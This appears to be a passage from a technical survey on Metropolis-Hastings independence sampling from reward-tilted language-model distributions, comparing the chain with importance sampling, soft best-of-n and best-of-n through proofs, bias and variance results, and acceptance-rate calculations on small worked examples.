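Deligiannidis and colleagues analyse a different block method, which accepts or rejects a whole batch of N draws by comparing average weights. When the average of w^p is finite for some p ≥ 2, their bound on the distance after n steps is proportional to 1 / (√N · (1 + n)^(p−1)). For a fixed total of M = N(1 + n) draws, the bound is proportional to N^(p−3/2) / M^(p−1), which is smallest at N = 1. This compares only upper bounds, but it is consistent with Yang and Liu's theorem.

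Tries that depend on one another can do better. Yang and Liu give an example with the states 1 to N, for even N, where the target is proportional to the state's number and the proposal is uniform. Two ordinary steps shrink the distance to the target to about a quarter. The sampler can instead propose a pair {j, N − j + 1} and choose between its two states in proportion to their weights. Every pair has the same total weight, so a single step gives an exact sample. Doing this for text would require sorting responses in advance into groups of nearly equal total weight, and there is no obvious way to do that with the base model.

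A more plausible variant for language models splits the state into a part that takes a lot of compute to generate and a part that takes little, and draws several versions of the second part for each draw of the first. This suits a long chain of reasoning followed by a short final answer, provided that the reward also takes little compute to evaluate for each new answer. To keep the acceptance rule correct, the method must also draw fresh alternative answers for the current response. Yang and Liu prove that the method's convergence rate per step is no slower than 1 − 1/W, but the exact rate, and therefore the gain from the extra answers, is unknown.

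## Finite-sample proofs: the comparison with importance sampling

A pool of M base-model responses and their rewards can be used to estimate an average under π_λ, such as the expected reward or the share of answers that contain code. It can also be used to return a single response whose distribution is close to π_λ, which is what a chatbot user needs. Importance sampling can do both with the same responses and rewards as the chain. It estimates averages with smaller variance when the pool is large, but for a single response, the chain's distribution is at least as close to π_λ at every pool size.

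### Estimating an average

Let f(y) be the quantity of interest and π_λ(f) its average under the target. Self-normalised importance sampling estimates this average by

[ ρ(y₁) f(y₁) + … + ρ(y_M) f(y_M) ] / [ ρ(y₁) + … + ρ(y_M) ]

Each response counts in proportion to its weight. The sum in the denominator estimates M·Z, so the user doesn't need to know Z.

The chain's time average uses the same pool with different coefficients. If the chain holds candidate j for N_j steps, the estimate is

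[ N₁ f(y₁) + … + N_M f(y_M) ] / M

and N_j is 0 for any candidate that the chain rejects. In a long run, the chain spends a share π_λ(y) of its steps at y, while y makes up a share π₀(y) of the proposals. Each draw of y therefore accounts for w(y) steps on average. The repeated copies act as random weights, whole numbers that average out to the weights that importance sampling uses directly. Two draws of the same response can end up with very different numbers of copies, depending on what the chain held when each arrived and what the base model produced next.

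This extra randomness costs precision. For large M, the variance of the importance sampling estimate is close to

(1/M) · E_{π_λ}[ w(y) (f(y) − π_λ(f))² ]

Deligiannidis and colleagues cite a general result by Deligiannidis and Lee (2018) that the variance from importance sampling is never larger than the variance of the chain's time average, if the chain's variance is finite. Because w(y) is at most W, the importance sampling variance is also never larger than the variance from rejection sampling with the same number of draws.

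The table adds importance sampling to the earlier comparison of variance factors for the four-response example at λ = 1. The variance factor is M times the variance of the estimate, divided by the variance of the estimated quantity under the target, so it is 1 for independent draws from the target. The chain's values come from the eigenvalues in Liu's 1996 paper.

| Quantity estimated | Importance sampling | Chain's time average | Rejection sampling |
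|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of D | 8.2 | 16.6 | 8.8 |
| Average reward | 3.8 | 9.1 | 8.8 |
| Split between A and B | 0.8 | 2.2 | 8.8 |

In the last row, importance sampling does better than independent draws from the target would. The base model produces A or B 90 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for the target, so the pool contains more information about the relative probabilities of A and B.

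Deligiannidis and colleagues list two known methods for removing some of the noise from a chain that has already been run: replacing each random accept-or-reject decision with its probability, and averaging over several orderings of the same proposals. If the rewards were stored, neither method requires another call to the language model.

Both estimates are also biased at finite M, and here the comparison is less one-sided. Deligiannidis and colleagues prove that the bias of importance sampling is close to

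−(1/M) · E_{π_λ}[ w(y) (f(y) − π_λ(f)) ]

For importance sampling, the bias in the estimated frequency of D is −0.58/M, an underestimate, because D has a large weight. The chain's average over all its states has a bias of about −0.69/M, since the early states still resemble base-model draws. With M = 100, discarding the first 50 states reduces the chain's underestimate to about 0.00003, compared with 0.006 for importance sampling.

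Discarding half the states roughly doubles the variance. The paper therefore recommends discarding a number that grows with M but more slowly than M, so that the increase in variance becomes negligible. When the weights are bounded, the remaining bias falls faster than any fixed power of 1/M. When the weights are unbounded, the bias still falls faster than 1/M if the average of w^p under the proposal is finite for some p > 2.

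In one large run, this difference hardly matters. At M = 100, the standard error of the importance sampling estimate for D is 0.08, more than ten times its bias. The bias becomes important when someone averages many small runs, because averaging shrinks the random errors but not a bias that all the runs share. This happens, for example, when estimating the target's expected reward over thousands of prompts with ten responses each.

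Deligiannidis and colleagues discuss this as a nested expectation. If the inner estimate has a bias of order 1/M and the user divides a total budget C optimally between prompts and responses, the mean squared error falls as C^(−2/3), compared with 1/C without the bias. They also analyse a way to remove the bias by running two linked chains whose states are whole pools and correcting the importance sampling estimate by the differences between the chains until they meet. An improved version of this estimator is as efficient as ordinary importance sampling for large pools, under conditions that hold for any bounded f when responses have a length cap.

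### Returning one response

Sampling-importance-resampling (SIR) draws M responses from the base model and returns response j with probability

exp(λ r(y_j)) / [ exp(λ r(y₁)) + … + exp(λ r(y_M)) ]

This formula is a softmax of the rewards, which is why *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gave the method its other name. In that paper λ is a temperature, the reciprocal of the reward coefficient λ used here. At λ = 0 the method picks from the pool uniformly at random, so its output is a draw from the base model. As λ grows, the probability concentrates on the response with the highest reward in the pool, and the method approaches best-of-n.

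SIR is only approximate because the total weight of the pool varies. Write S_M for the distribution of its output. Compared with the target,

S_M(y)/π_λ(y) = M · E[ 1 / ( w(y) + w(Y₂) + … + w(Y_M) ) ]

where the Y's are independent base-model draws. A response with a large weight raises the total in every pool that contains it, which lowers its own chance of selection. High-reward responses therefore come out less often than they should.

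*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence between the target and S_M falls at least as fast as 1/M. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, give the bound explicitly:

KL(π_λ ‖ S_M) ≤ log( 1 + Var(w)/M )

Here Var(w) is the variance of the normalised weight under the base model. It is 1.26 in the four-response example, so the bound at M = 10 is 0.12 nats. Geuter and colleagues apply soft best-of-n to one reasoning step at a time, so the bound there covers each step rather than the whole response.

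*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves a different guarantee, that the output's distance from the base model, KL(S_M ‖ π₀), never exceeds KL(π_λ ‖ π₀). A λ chosen to limit KL(π_λ ‖ π₀) therefore keeps the output within the same limit at any M. The paper also shows how to monitor this distance using only the rewards. The quantity to track is log M minus the entropy of the pool's weights, after they are normalized to sum to 1. Averaged over pools, it is at least KL(S_M ‖ π₀) and exceeds KL(π_λ ‖ π₀) by less than log 2.

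### The chain as a noisy maximum

The chain processes its candidates in order, which makes it look quite unlike SIR. Kurennoy and colleagues show that its output nevertheless has a simple description in terms of the whole pool. Draw M responses from the base model, give each an independent number U_j uniform between 0 and 1, and return the response with the largest value of

ρ(y_j) / U_j

The result has exactly the same distribution as the last state of a chain that starts at the first draw and uses the other M − 1 draws as proposals.

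Two candidates are enough to show why. Suppose their weights are a and b, with a smaller than b. The draws are independent, so both orders are equally likely. If the candidate with weight b comes second, the chain always accepts it. If it comes first, the chain moves to the other candidate with probability a/b. The chain therefore returns the lower-weight candidate with probability a/(2b). Under the rule with uniform numbers, that candidate is selected when U_a is less than (a/b)·U_b, which also has probability a/(2b). SIR returns it with probability a/(a + b), which is larger because a + b is less than 2b.

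For larger pools, the proof is by induction, conditioning on which candidate comes last. The equivalence holds on average over orderings, but the two rules can differ for a particular ordering. For example, they differ when the lower-weight candidate comes first, because the chain is then certain to replace it.

Taking logarithms puts the three methods in the same form:

- Best-of-n returns the candidate with the largest r(y_j).
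- The chain returns the candidate with the largest λ r(y_j) + E_j, where E_j = −log U_j is exponential noise with mean 1.
- SIR returns the candidate with the largest λ r(y_j) + G_j, where G_j is standard Gumbel noise.

Gumbel noise is distributed as −log(−log V) for a uniform V. Its standard deviation is 1.28, compared with 1 for the exponential noise, and it can be negative. In units of reward, both kinds of noise scale as 1/λ, so for a fixed pool and a large enough λ, the chain and SIR both return the highest-reward candidate almost every time.

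The representation is also useful for splitting the work between machines. Each machine processes its own batch and keeps the winning response along with its value of ρ/U. Choosing the response with the largest value gives the same output distribution as running one chain on all the candidates. A user can later increase the budget by adding another batch in the same way.

It also shows how the chain's output differs from the target. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that if the largest value of ρ/U in the pool is t, the returned response follows the target restricted to responses with weight at most t. When t exceeds every possible weight, the output is an exact draw from the target. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − 1/W)^M, which also governed how quickly the chain reaches its top response. In the four-response example with ten draws, the probability is 70 per cent. Otherwise, the restriction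 removes D and sometimes other responses.

### Why the chain is at least as close as SIR

The main theorem of Kurennoy and colleagues compares H_M, the distribution of the chain's output after M draws, with S_M. It covers every f-divergence, which is any measure of the form

D_f(μ ‖ π_λ) = Σ_y π_λ(y) · f( μ(y)/π_λ(y) )

for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = |u − 1|/2 gives total variation distance, u log u gives KL(μ ‖ π_λ), and −log u gives the KL divergence in the other direction. The theorem states that

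D_f(H_M ‖ π_λ) ≤ D_f(S_M ‖ π_λ)

for every M and every such f. For total variation and both KL divergences, the inequality is strict whenever M is at least 2 and the target differs from the base model. Wasserstein distances are not f-divergences, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

The proof runs both selectors on the same pool with the same uniform numbers. The chain's noise is E_j = −log U_j as before, and SIR's can be G_j = −log(−log(1 − U_j)), which has the right distribution because 1 − U_j is uniform too. The difference between them is

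E_j − G_j = log[ −log(1 − U_j) / U_j ]

This difference is never negative and increases with U_j. SIR's score for a candidate is therefore never higher than the chain's, and the gap is larger for candidates with less exponential noise.

Suppose the chain's rule picks candidate i and SIR picks a different candidate, j. Candidate i had the higher score before the deductions, so SIR can only have picked j because i has the larger deduction, and therefore the smaller exponential noise. Since i scored higher despite its smaller noise, its reward must be higher than j's. So whenever the two selectors disagree on the same pool, the chain returns the response with the higher reward. The chain's expected reward is therefore at least as high as SIR's at every M.

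A higher expected reward does not by itself mean that a distribution is closer to the target. Best-of-n has an even higher expected reward than the chain, but can be much further from the target. The proof also relies on the chain returning high-weight responses too rarely. The chain's output is a mixture of restricted targets, and each restriction removes the highest weights first, so the ratio h(y) = H_M(y)/π_λ(y) never increases with the weight. SIR returns high-weight responses even less often than the chain.

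Convexity turns this into the inequality. A convex function lies above its tangent lines, so f(s) ≥ f(h) + f′(h)(s − h). Setting s = S_M(y)/π_λ(y), multiplying by π_λ(y) and summing over responses gives

D_f(S_M ‖ π_λ) − D_f(H_M ‖ π_λ) ≥ E_{S_M}[ f′(h(y)) ] − E_{H_M}[ f′(h(y)) ]

Since f′ increases and h decreases with the weight, f′(h(y)) is lower for responses with higher weights. The chain selects higher weights, so the right-hand side cannot be negative. (Where f has a corner, as total variation does, the slope just to the right of it takes the place of f′.)

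With ten draws in the four-response example at λ = 1, the output distributions are as follows.

| Response | Target | Chain | SIR | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.263 | 0.275 | 0.311 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.357 | 0.374 | 0.385 | 0.343 |
| C | 0.292 | 0.290 | 0.254 | 0.556 |
| D | 0.088 | 0.062 | 0.051 | 0.096 |
| Total variation distance from target | 0 | 0.028 | 0.075 | 0.272 |

The average reward is 1.14 for the chain, 1.05 for SIR and 1.74 for best-of-10, compared with 1.20 for the target. With only two draws, the distances for the chain and SIR are much closer, at 0.207 and 0.218.

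The same ordering of weights extends the result of Phan and colleagues to the chain. The ratio H_M(y)/π₀(y) rises with the weight, so the average of its logarithm is at least as high under the target as under H_M. That average is KL(H_M ‖ π₀) under H_M and KL(π_λ ‖ π₀) − KL(π_λ ‖ H_M) under the target. The chain's output is therefore never further from the base model, in KL divergence, than the target is.

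Kurennoy and colleagues prove the theorem for combinations of models. They state in one sentence that it extends directly to reward-tilted targets, with soft best-of-n as the SIR method. The proof supports this, because the only fact it uses about the target is that it equals the proposal multiplied by a positive weight. The proof also requires the chain to start from a base-model draw, so it does not cover a chain that starts from the model's single most likely text.

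The theorem is about the distribution of a single output when a fresh pool is drawn each time. It doesn't cover estimates that use the whole pool, so it doesn't conflict with importance sampling's lower variance for averages. It also doesn't cover returning several responses from one pool, because those responses depend on one another.

Kurennoy and colleagues prove that the result extends to the multiple-try steps that Yang and Liu compared with ordinary steps by their worst-case rates. A chain that starts from the base model and follows a schedule of these steps, fixed in advance, ends no closer to the target than the ordinary chain with the same M. This remains true if the schedule also includes up to two steps that pool the current response with fresh draws and apply SIR to the whole set, provided that one of those is the first step in the schedule.

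### Two responses

The smallest useful case has two responses, each with base probability 1/2, and weights of 1/2 and 1, so the target probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. Rewards of 0 and 1 with λ = log 2 give the same ratio of weights.

Take M = 2. With probability 1/4 both draws are the first response, and any selector returns it. With probability 1/2 the pool contains one of each. SIR then picks the first response with probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1) = 1/3, and the chain ends on it with probability 1/4. Altogether,

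SIR: 1/4 + (1/2)(1/3) = 5/12 ≈ 0.417

chain: 1/4 + (1/2)(1/4) = 3/8 = 0.375

The target value is 0.333, so the total variation error is 0.167 for a single base-model draw, 0.083 for SIR, and 0.042 for the chain.

The chain's advantage over SIR grows with further draws. Here W is 4/3, so each additional draw divides the chain's error by exactly four. According to Kurennoy and colleagues, SIR's error in this case is close to 4/(27M). At M = 10, SIR's error is about 0.015, while the chain's is below one in a million.

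They use the same case to correct a published lower bound. By their account, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* states that SIR's total variation error can fall no faster than 1/√M. The exact calculation shows that the error falls as 1/M, in agreement with the general formula for the bias of importance sampling. The 2025 paper's upper bound remains valid, although here the KL divergence falls as 1/M², faster than the bound requires.

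Some rules do better than the chain in this case. Selecting in proportion to the squares of the weights returns the first response with probability 0.35 at M = 2, an error of 0.017. But squaring the weights doubles the effective reward coefficient, so with a large pool this rule converges to probabilities of 1/5 and 4/5 instead of the target. Kurennoy and colleagues prove more generally that, among rules that use only the weights in the pool, any rule whose output distribution is closer to the target than the chain's in one problem must be further away in another, whether the measure is total variation or KL divergence. A rule that also uses the base probabilities to detect that the pool contains every possible response could improve on the chain here without doing worse elsewhere, but no pool of language-model responses comes close to containing every possible response.

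### What each additional draw adds

The same paper also shows that the divergence D_f(H_M ‖ π_λ) never rises as the budget M grows, and that each additional draw reduces it by no more than the one before. The regularised objective J falls short of its maximum by (1/λ) times a KL divergence, so J has diminishing returns too. In the four-response example at λ = 1, J goes from 0.51 with one draw to 0.70 with two, 0.76 with three and 0.78 with four, compared with a maximum of 0.82.

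Users can't compute these values for real responses, because they don't know Z or the output distribution. They can compute a lower bound on the improvement from the recorded weights:

G_M = log[ (ρ(y₁) + … + ρ(y_M)) / M ] − (λ/M) [ r(y₁) + … + r(y_M) ]

G_M is the log of the pool's average weight minus the average of its log weights. It is zero when all the rewards are equal and positive otherwise. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that the chain's expected improvement in J over the base model is at least 1/λ times the average of G_M over pools. Their proof is for combined models, but the argument again depends only on the form of the weights.

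The base model's divergence from the target is log Z minus its average log weight. SIR's divergence is at most log Z minus the expected log of the pool's average weight. Subtracting the second expression from the first cancels log Z and leaves the average of G_M, which is a lower bound on how much SIR reduces the divergence. The chain does at least as well as SIR, so the same bound holds for the chain and cannot be used to measure the difference between the two methods.

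In the four-response example, a pool of six A's, three B's and one C has G₁₀ = 0.27, while the chain's true improvement at M = 10 is 0.31. The value from a single pool is noisy, and the guarantee applies to the average over many pools. As M grows, that average approaches the maximum possible improvement.

Bounding the improvement from below is much easier than showing that little error remains. The pool above contains no D, and nothing in it reveals whether D exists, how high its reward is or how much of the target it accounts for. Kurennoy and colleagues turn this into an impossibility theorem. Scale the weights so that none can exceed 1, and suppose that Z is 0.01, that the chain uses 17 draws and that a checking procedure sees 50 responses with their weights. If the procedure's upper limits on the chain's total variation error are correct at least 95 per cent of the time in every problem,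 it must report a limit of at least 0.33 in at least 45 per cent of cases. This is true even when the actual error is zero. The procedure has to allow for a rare, high-weight response that its sample missed. (When the target puts enough probability on such responses, no selector can do well.)

### Deciding when to stop

All these guarantees assume that the user sets M without looking at the candidates. Kurennoy and colleagues give a counterexample with the two responses above. A user draws one candidate, stops if it has the smaller weight, and otherwise takes one more step of the chain. The output is the first response with probability 1/2 + (1/2)(1/4) = 5/8. The total variation error is then 0.292, which is worse than the 0.167 error of an unmodified base-model draw.

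A more natural stopping rule also fails. Suppose the user stops as soon as the chain holds the higher-reward response, and allows at most three draws. The output is then the lower-reward response only if all three draws produce it, which has probability 1/8. The error is 0.208, again worse than the base model's, because the rule returns the higher-reward response too often. Always running the chain for all three draws gives an error of 0.010.

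A random budget is safe if it is independent of the candidates and of the selector's random numbers, but it provably does no better than a fixed budget of the same average size. A time limit can accidentally violate this independence. Long responses take longer to generate, so the number of candidates that finish before the deadline depends on their lengths. Fixing the number of responses in advance and waiting for all of them avoids the problem.

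## Calculations of the acceptance rate as the reward coefficient grows

In the four-response example, a chain whose current response is D rejects 89 per cent of its proposals at λ = 1 and 98.9 per cent at λ = 5. Both cases use the same base model for proposals, and only the weights differ.

### Leaving a high-weight response

Let A(y) be the probability that a chain holding y accepts its next proposal. If Y′ is a draw from the base model, then

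A(y) = E[ min{ 1, w(Y′)/w(y) } ]

Removing the cap at 1 cannot lower this average. The normalised weights average 1 under the base model, so

A(y) ≤ E[ w(Y′) ] / w(y) = 1/w(y)

While the chain holds a response that is 100 times more likely under the target than under the base model, it accepts at most one proposal in 100 on average. The base model proposes that response only one hundredth as often as the target requires, so each draw of it must account for 100 steps on average for the chain to converge to the target.

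For high weights the bound is close to the exact value. The chain always accepts a proposal with a higher weight and accepts the others in proportion to their weight, which gives

A(y) = P( w(Y′) > w(y) ) + F(y)/w(y)

Here F(y) is the target's probability of responses with weight at most w(y). For C at λ = 1, F is 0.912 and the formula gives 0.010 + 0.282 = 0.292, compared with a bound of 0.309. In *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions*, Brown (2026) uses a lower bound of the same form as the second term to bound the time the chain spends at high-weight responses.

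Each proposal is independent of the last, so A(y) stays the same however long the chain has waited at y. *Flow-based sampling for multimodal and extended-mode distributions in lattice field theory* (2021), a physics paper that uses the same kind of sampler, points out that the number of rejections after an arrival at y therefore follows a geometric distribution. Its mean is 1/A(y) − 1, which for D is 7.8 rejections at λ = 1 and 93 at λ = 5.

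### The average over the target

The stationary acceptance rate, α, is the average of A(y) when the held response follows the target. Since π_λ(y) = π₀(y) w(y), the held response's weight multiplies the minimum and cancels its denominator:

α = Σ_y π₀(y) w(y) · Σ_y′ π₀(y′) min{ 1, w(y′)/w(y) } = E[ min{ w(Y), w(Y′) } ]

where Y and Y′ are now two independent draws from the base model. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the distance between them, and both weights average 1, so

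α = 1 − ½ E| w(Y) − w(Y′) |

*Stein Guidance without Gradients* (2026), a paper on steering diffusion models, proves that the stationary rejection rate is half the mean absolute difference between the weights of two independent proposals, with the weights scaled to average 1. This is the Gini coefficient of the weights. Economists use the same coefficient to measure income inequality, where it is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when a few people have nearly all of it. The stationary acceptance rate is therefore one minus the Gini coefficient of the weights.

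The same paper shows that the rejection rate is at most √(Var(w)/2). In the four-response example at λ = 1, this bound is 0.79 and the true rejection rate is 0.42. Once the variance exceeds 2, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) proves that α is at least 1/W, the acceptance rate of rejection sampling.

Iso and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating generative samplers for lattice field theory by scale*, express the rejection rate as the total variation distance between the distribution of the pair (held response, proposed response) and the distribution of the same pair in reverse order. If one can usually tell from the two responses which came from the target, most proposals are rejected.

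Detailed balance gives a further form that makes the effect of λ easy to see. Let X be a draw from the target. The chain accepts every proposal with a higher reward, and at stationarity it makes downward moves exactly as often as upward ones. Adding the ties, which it also accepts, gives

α = P( r(Y′) > r(X) ) + P( r(Y′) ≥ r(X) )

As λ rises, the target's probability of a reward above any given level c rises or stays the same, because its derivative with respect to λ is the covariance, under the target, between the reward and the event that the reward exceeds c, which is never negative. The held rewards therefore increase while the distribution of proposed rewards stays the same, so both probabilities fall. The weights become more unequal, with the highest-reward responses taking a growing share of the total.

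### Four responses, one of them rare

The smaller of two weights reaches a given level only when both do. The probabilities of a reward of at least 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.01, so

α = [ 1 + 0.4² (e^λ − 1) + 0.1² (e^{2λ} − e^λ) + 0.01² (e^{3λ} − e^{2λ}) ] / Z

At λ = 1 this is 1.323/2.281, or 58 per cent.

| λ | Target probability of D | Acceptance while holding D | Stationary acceptance rate |
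|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 11.4% | 58% |
| 2 | 34% | 2.9% | 21% |
| 3 | 65% | 1.5% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 94% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| limit | 100% | 1% | 1% |

As λ grows, the acceptance rate approaches the base probability of D. In that limit, the chain holds D and accepts only new copies of it, so the text never changes. Even at λ = 5, most accepted proposals are copies of the held response, and only about one proposal in 700 changes it.

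### Gaussian rewards

Now suppose that the base model's rewards follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. Tilting a normal distribution by exp(λ r) leaves its standard deviation alone and moves its mean up by λσ². The held reward then exceeds the proposed one by λσ² on average, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of σ√2. Ties have probability zero, so the formula for α becomes

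α = 2Φ(−λσ/√2) = erfc(λσ/2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and erfc is the complementary error function. Iso and Wang give this result together with the upper bound exp(−λ²σ²/4).

The table also lists the acceptance rate from the median held response, whose reward equals the target's mean reward. Its weight is exp(λ²σ²/2), so A(y) = Φ(−λσ) + ½ exp(−λ²σ²/2).

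| λσ | Stationary acceptance rate | Acceptance from the median held response | KL(π_λ ‖ π₀), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 46% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 16% | 9.0% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.4% | 0.69% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.02% | 8.0 |

The product λσ is also the number of standard deviations by which the target's average reward exceeds the base model's. At λσ = 4, the chain accepts about one proposal in 210 on average. But half the time, its current response has a reward so high that it accepts at most one proposal in 5,000. The average is higher because the chain occasionally moves to a response with a lower reward and then accepts many proposals in quick succession.

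The acceptance rate can look much better than the weights justify. The effective sample size, a common measure of the weights, is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. It estimates how many independent target draws an importance-weighted pool is equivalent to. With Gaussian rewards, it approaches a fraction exp(−λ²σ²) of the number of draws. *Stochastic Path Sampler For Lattice Field Theory* (2026) predicts acceptance from effective sample size, because the same variance determines both. At λσ = 3, the chain accepts one proposal in 30, while importance sampling needs about 8,100 draws for each effective one.

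Longer responses can lower the acceptance rate even at a fixed λ. If the reward is the sum of independent scores for each sentence, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, then at λ = 1 the acceptance rate is 48 per cent for responses of four sentences, 16 per cent for 16 sentences and 0.5 per cent for 64. This is a well-known problem with independence samplers. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) shows that acceptance falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, and gives this as the reason practitioners rarely use such samplers outside simple, low-dimensional problems. The acceptance rate need not fall with length if the reward scores the response as a whole, since the spread of such a reward may not grow with length.

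No real reward is exactly Gaussian. The formula depends heavily on the upper tail of the reward distribution, which is the hardest part to estimate from a modest sample of base-model responses.

### Pass or fail

For the answer-checking reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, with a base pass rate of q, the stationary acceptance rate is

α = [ 1 + q² (e^λ − 1) ] / [ 1 + q (e^λ − 1) ]

With q = 0.01 and λ = 5, the acceptance rate is 41 per cent, but this is an average of two very different rates. The chain accepts only 1.7 per cent of proposals when its current response passes, and all of them when its current response fails. The average is weighted by the target distribution, under which 60 per cent of responses pass.

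A stationary chain rejects its next ten proposals with probability 0.51, because it probably holds a passing response, and leaving one takes about 60 proposals on average. If every proposal had a 41 per cent chance of being accepted, the probability of ten rejections in a row would be only about 0.005.

At λ = 10, 99.6 per cent of responses drawn from the target distribution pass. The average acceptance rate falls to 1.4 per cent, close to the 1.0 per cent rate when the chain's current response passes.

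The rate levels off near 1 per cent here and for the four responses, whereas with Gaussian rewards it keeps falling towards zero. Let b be the base model's total probability of producing a response with the highest possible reward. As λ grows, the held response almost always has this reward. A proposal then cannot have a higher reward and has an equal one with probability b, so α tends to b. It never drops below b, because W is at most 1/b. When every response has a better one, as with Gaussian rewards, b is zero and α tends to zero.

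With a length cap there are finitely many responses, so a best one always exists. But if the only best response is a text of 500 tokens, each with probability one half given the text before it, its probability is 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵¹. For any λ used in practice, the acceptance rate then behaves as if its limit were zero. For answer checking, b is the pass rate, which may be high enough to be usable. For a judge that gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10, b is the probability of a 10, which lies between these two cases.

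### The first draws of a run

All of these rates are for a chain that already follows the target distribution. A new chain's starting response and first proposal are both drawn from the base model. The proposal therefore has at least as high a reward as the starting response with probability one half or more, so the chain accepts it at least half the time, whatever λ is. In the four-response example at λ = 5, the chain accepts its first proposal 73 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent at stationarity.

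Early acceptance is not evidence that the chain is accurate. After that first proposal, the chain is at D with probability 0.02, while the target probability is 0.94. *Stein Guidance without Gradients* therefore bounds the error after one update and the stationary rejection rate separately.

As λ grows without limit, the chain refuses every proposal with a lower reward and keeps only improvements. If rewards are continuous, so that ties have probability zero, each of the first n draws is equally likely to be the best of them. The chain accepts the nth draw only when it is the best so far, which happens with probability 1/n. Over M draws, the expected number of acceptances is

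1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M

or about 4.2 for 100 draws and 6.5 for 1,000. At the end the chain holds the best response in the pool, so its output is that of best-of-n with n = M, as the exponential-noise form of the chain also implies. If several candidates tie for the highest reward, the chain ends on the last of them.

At finite λ, the chain also accepts some proposals with lower rewards than the current response, so the chance of accepting draw n is at least 1/n. It is also at least the stationary rate α, because before convergence the current response tends to have a lower weight than a draw from the target would, which makes the chain more likely to accept a new proposal. The acceptance rate in a short run therefore overstates the long-run rate. With Gaussian rewards and λσ = 4, a run of 50 draws accepts at least 7 per cent of its proposals on average, about 15 times the stationary rate.

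When λ is large but finite, best-of-n can also describe the chain's output better than the target distribution does. At λ = 5 in the four-response example, the chain is at D after ten draws with probability 0.0954. Best-of-10 returns D with probability 0.0956, while the target probability is 0.94. Nearly all of the gap between the chain and the target comes from cases where none of the ten draws is D.

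### Attempts to raise the rate

Users of other Metropolis-Hastings samplers respond to a low acceptance rate by taking smaller steps. A random-walk sampler proposes a point near the current one, and the user sets the typical distance. *Network Meta-Analysis* (2022) gives an example in which the sampler accepts 92.5 per cent of proposals when the steps have a standard deviation of 0.25, 43 per cent when it is 2.5 and 12.9 per cent when it is 10. The chains with the smallest and largest steps explore slowly. The middle rate is close to the optimum, which is about 44 per cent in one dimension and declines to 23 per cent in many dimensions.

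The independence sampler has no step size for tuning its acceptance rate, because λ and the distribution of the reward fix that rate. The target rate of 23 to 44 per cent does not apply either, and a rate closer to 1 is better for this sampler, since a proposal distribution identical to the target distribution would give a rate of exactly 1 and independent draws. Suffix resampling has something like a step size, the share of the text that it regenerates, but it is a different method with a different acceptance ratio. Faria and colleagues chose suffix resampling for *Quest* partly because a poorly suited proposal leads to low acceptance and impractically slow convergence.

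Scaling down the rewards raises the acceptance rate by changing the target. Halving every reward is the same as halving λ. *D-DOIT* (2026), which presents a method for discrete diffusion models, makes the same observation about its guidance strength, which it combines with the temperature into one effective coefficient. In the four-response example at λ = 3, halving the rewards raises the acceptance rate from 7.0 to 37 per cent and lowers the target probability of D from 65 to 19 per cent. Clipping all rewards at 2 instead gives an acceptance rate of 17 per cent and a target probability of 8.6 per cent for D. A higher acceptance rate alone is not a reason to prefer either new target.

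Raising the base model's temperature makes unusual responses more common, and some of them may have high rewards. But the acceptance rule must then correct for the changed proposal to keep the same target, as *D-DOIT* notes for its smoothed proposals. This correction can easily make the weights more unequal.

Iso and Wang relax the acceptance test in a different way. Their samplers generate configurations of a physical field on a grid, and small errors at every grid point add up to very unequal weights. They base the test only on the configuration's overall magnetisation, and prove that this accepts at least as often as the full test. On their largest grid, the effective sample size is below a thousandth of the number of draws, but the test on magnetisation still accepts about 80 per cent of proposals. However, only the magnetisation reaches its correct distribution, and everything else keeps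 the distribution that the generator gave it.

With a reward-tilted target, an acceptance test based on the reward alone is the same as the ordinary test, because a response's weight already depends only on its reward. A test based on a coarser summary, such as whether the reward exceeds some threshold, would accept more often, but the chain would no longer favour higher rewards among responses above the threshold.

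Raising λ gradually from a small value helps samplers that move in small steps, because they can cross regions of low reward before the target becomes too steep. The independence sampler does not need to cross these regions, since it draws every proposal from the base model regardless of the current response. A gradual increase does not change the proposals, so the chain still cannot enter a set of responses more often than the base model proposes it. Brown uses this limit to prove a lower bound on the error.

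Raising λ gradually can do worse than keeping it fixed. If the four-response chain runs for nine steps while λ rises from 1 to 5 in increments of 0.5, it ends at D with probability 0.092. With λ = 5 throughout, the probability is 0.095. Both chains propose D equally often, but the chain with the gradual schedule is more likely to leave D in the early steps, when its λ is lower.

### When low acceptance is harmless

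In the earlier pass/fail example with a 1 per cent pass rate and λ = 10, the chain accepts 1.4 per cent of its proposals. If it starts from a base-model sample, its total variation distance from the target is only 0.006 after 500 draws. By then the base model has almost certainly produced a passing response, and all passing responses have the same reward, so the later rejections do no harm to someone who needs a single answer.

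Gaussian rewards with λσ = 3.46 give the same stationary acceptance rate, but 500 draws are far too few to approximate the target well. Half of the target's probability lies on responses with rewards more than 3.46 standard deviations above the base model's average. The base model produces such a response about 27 times in 100,000 draws, so the probability of getting at least one in 500 draws is 0.13. The chain therefore returns such a response at most 13 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent, and its distance from the target is at least 0.37.

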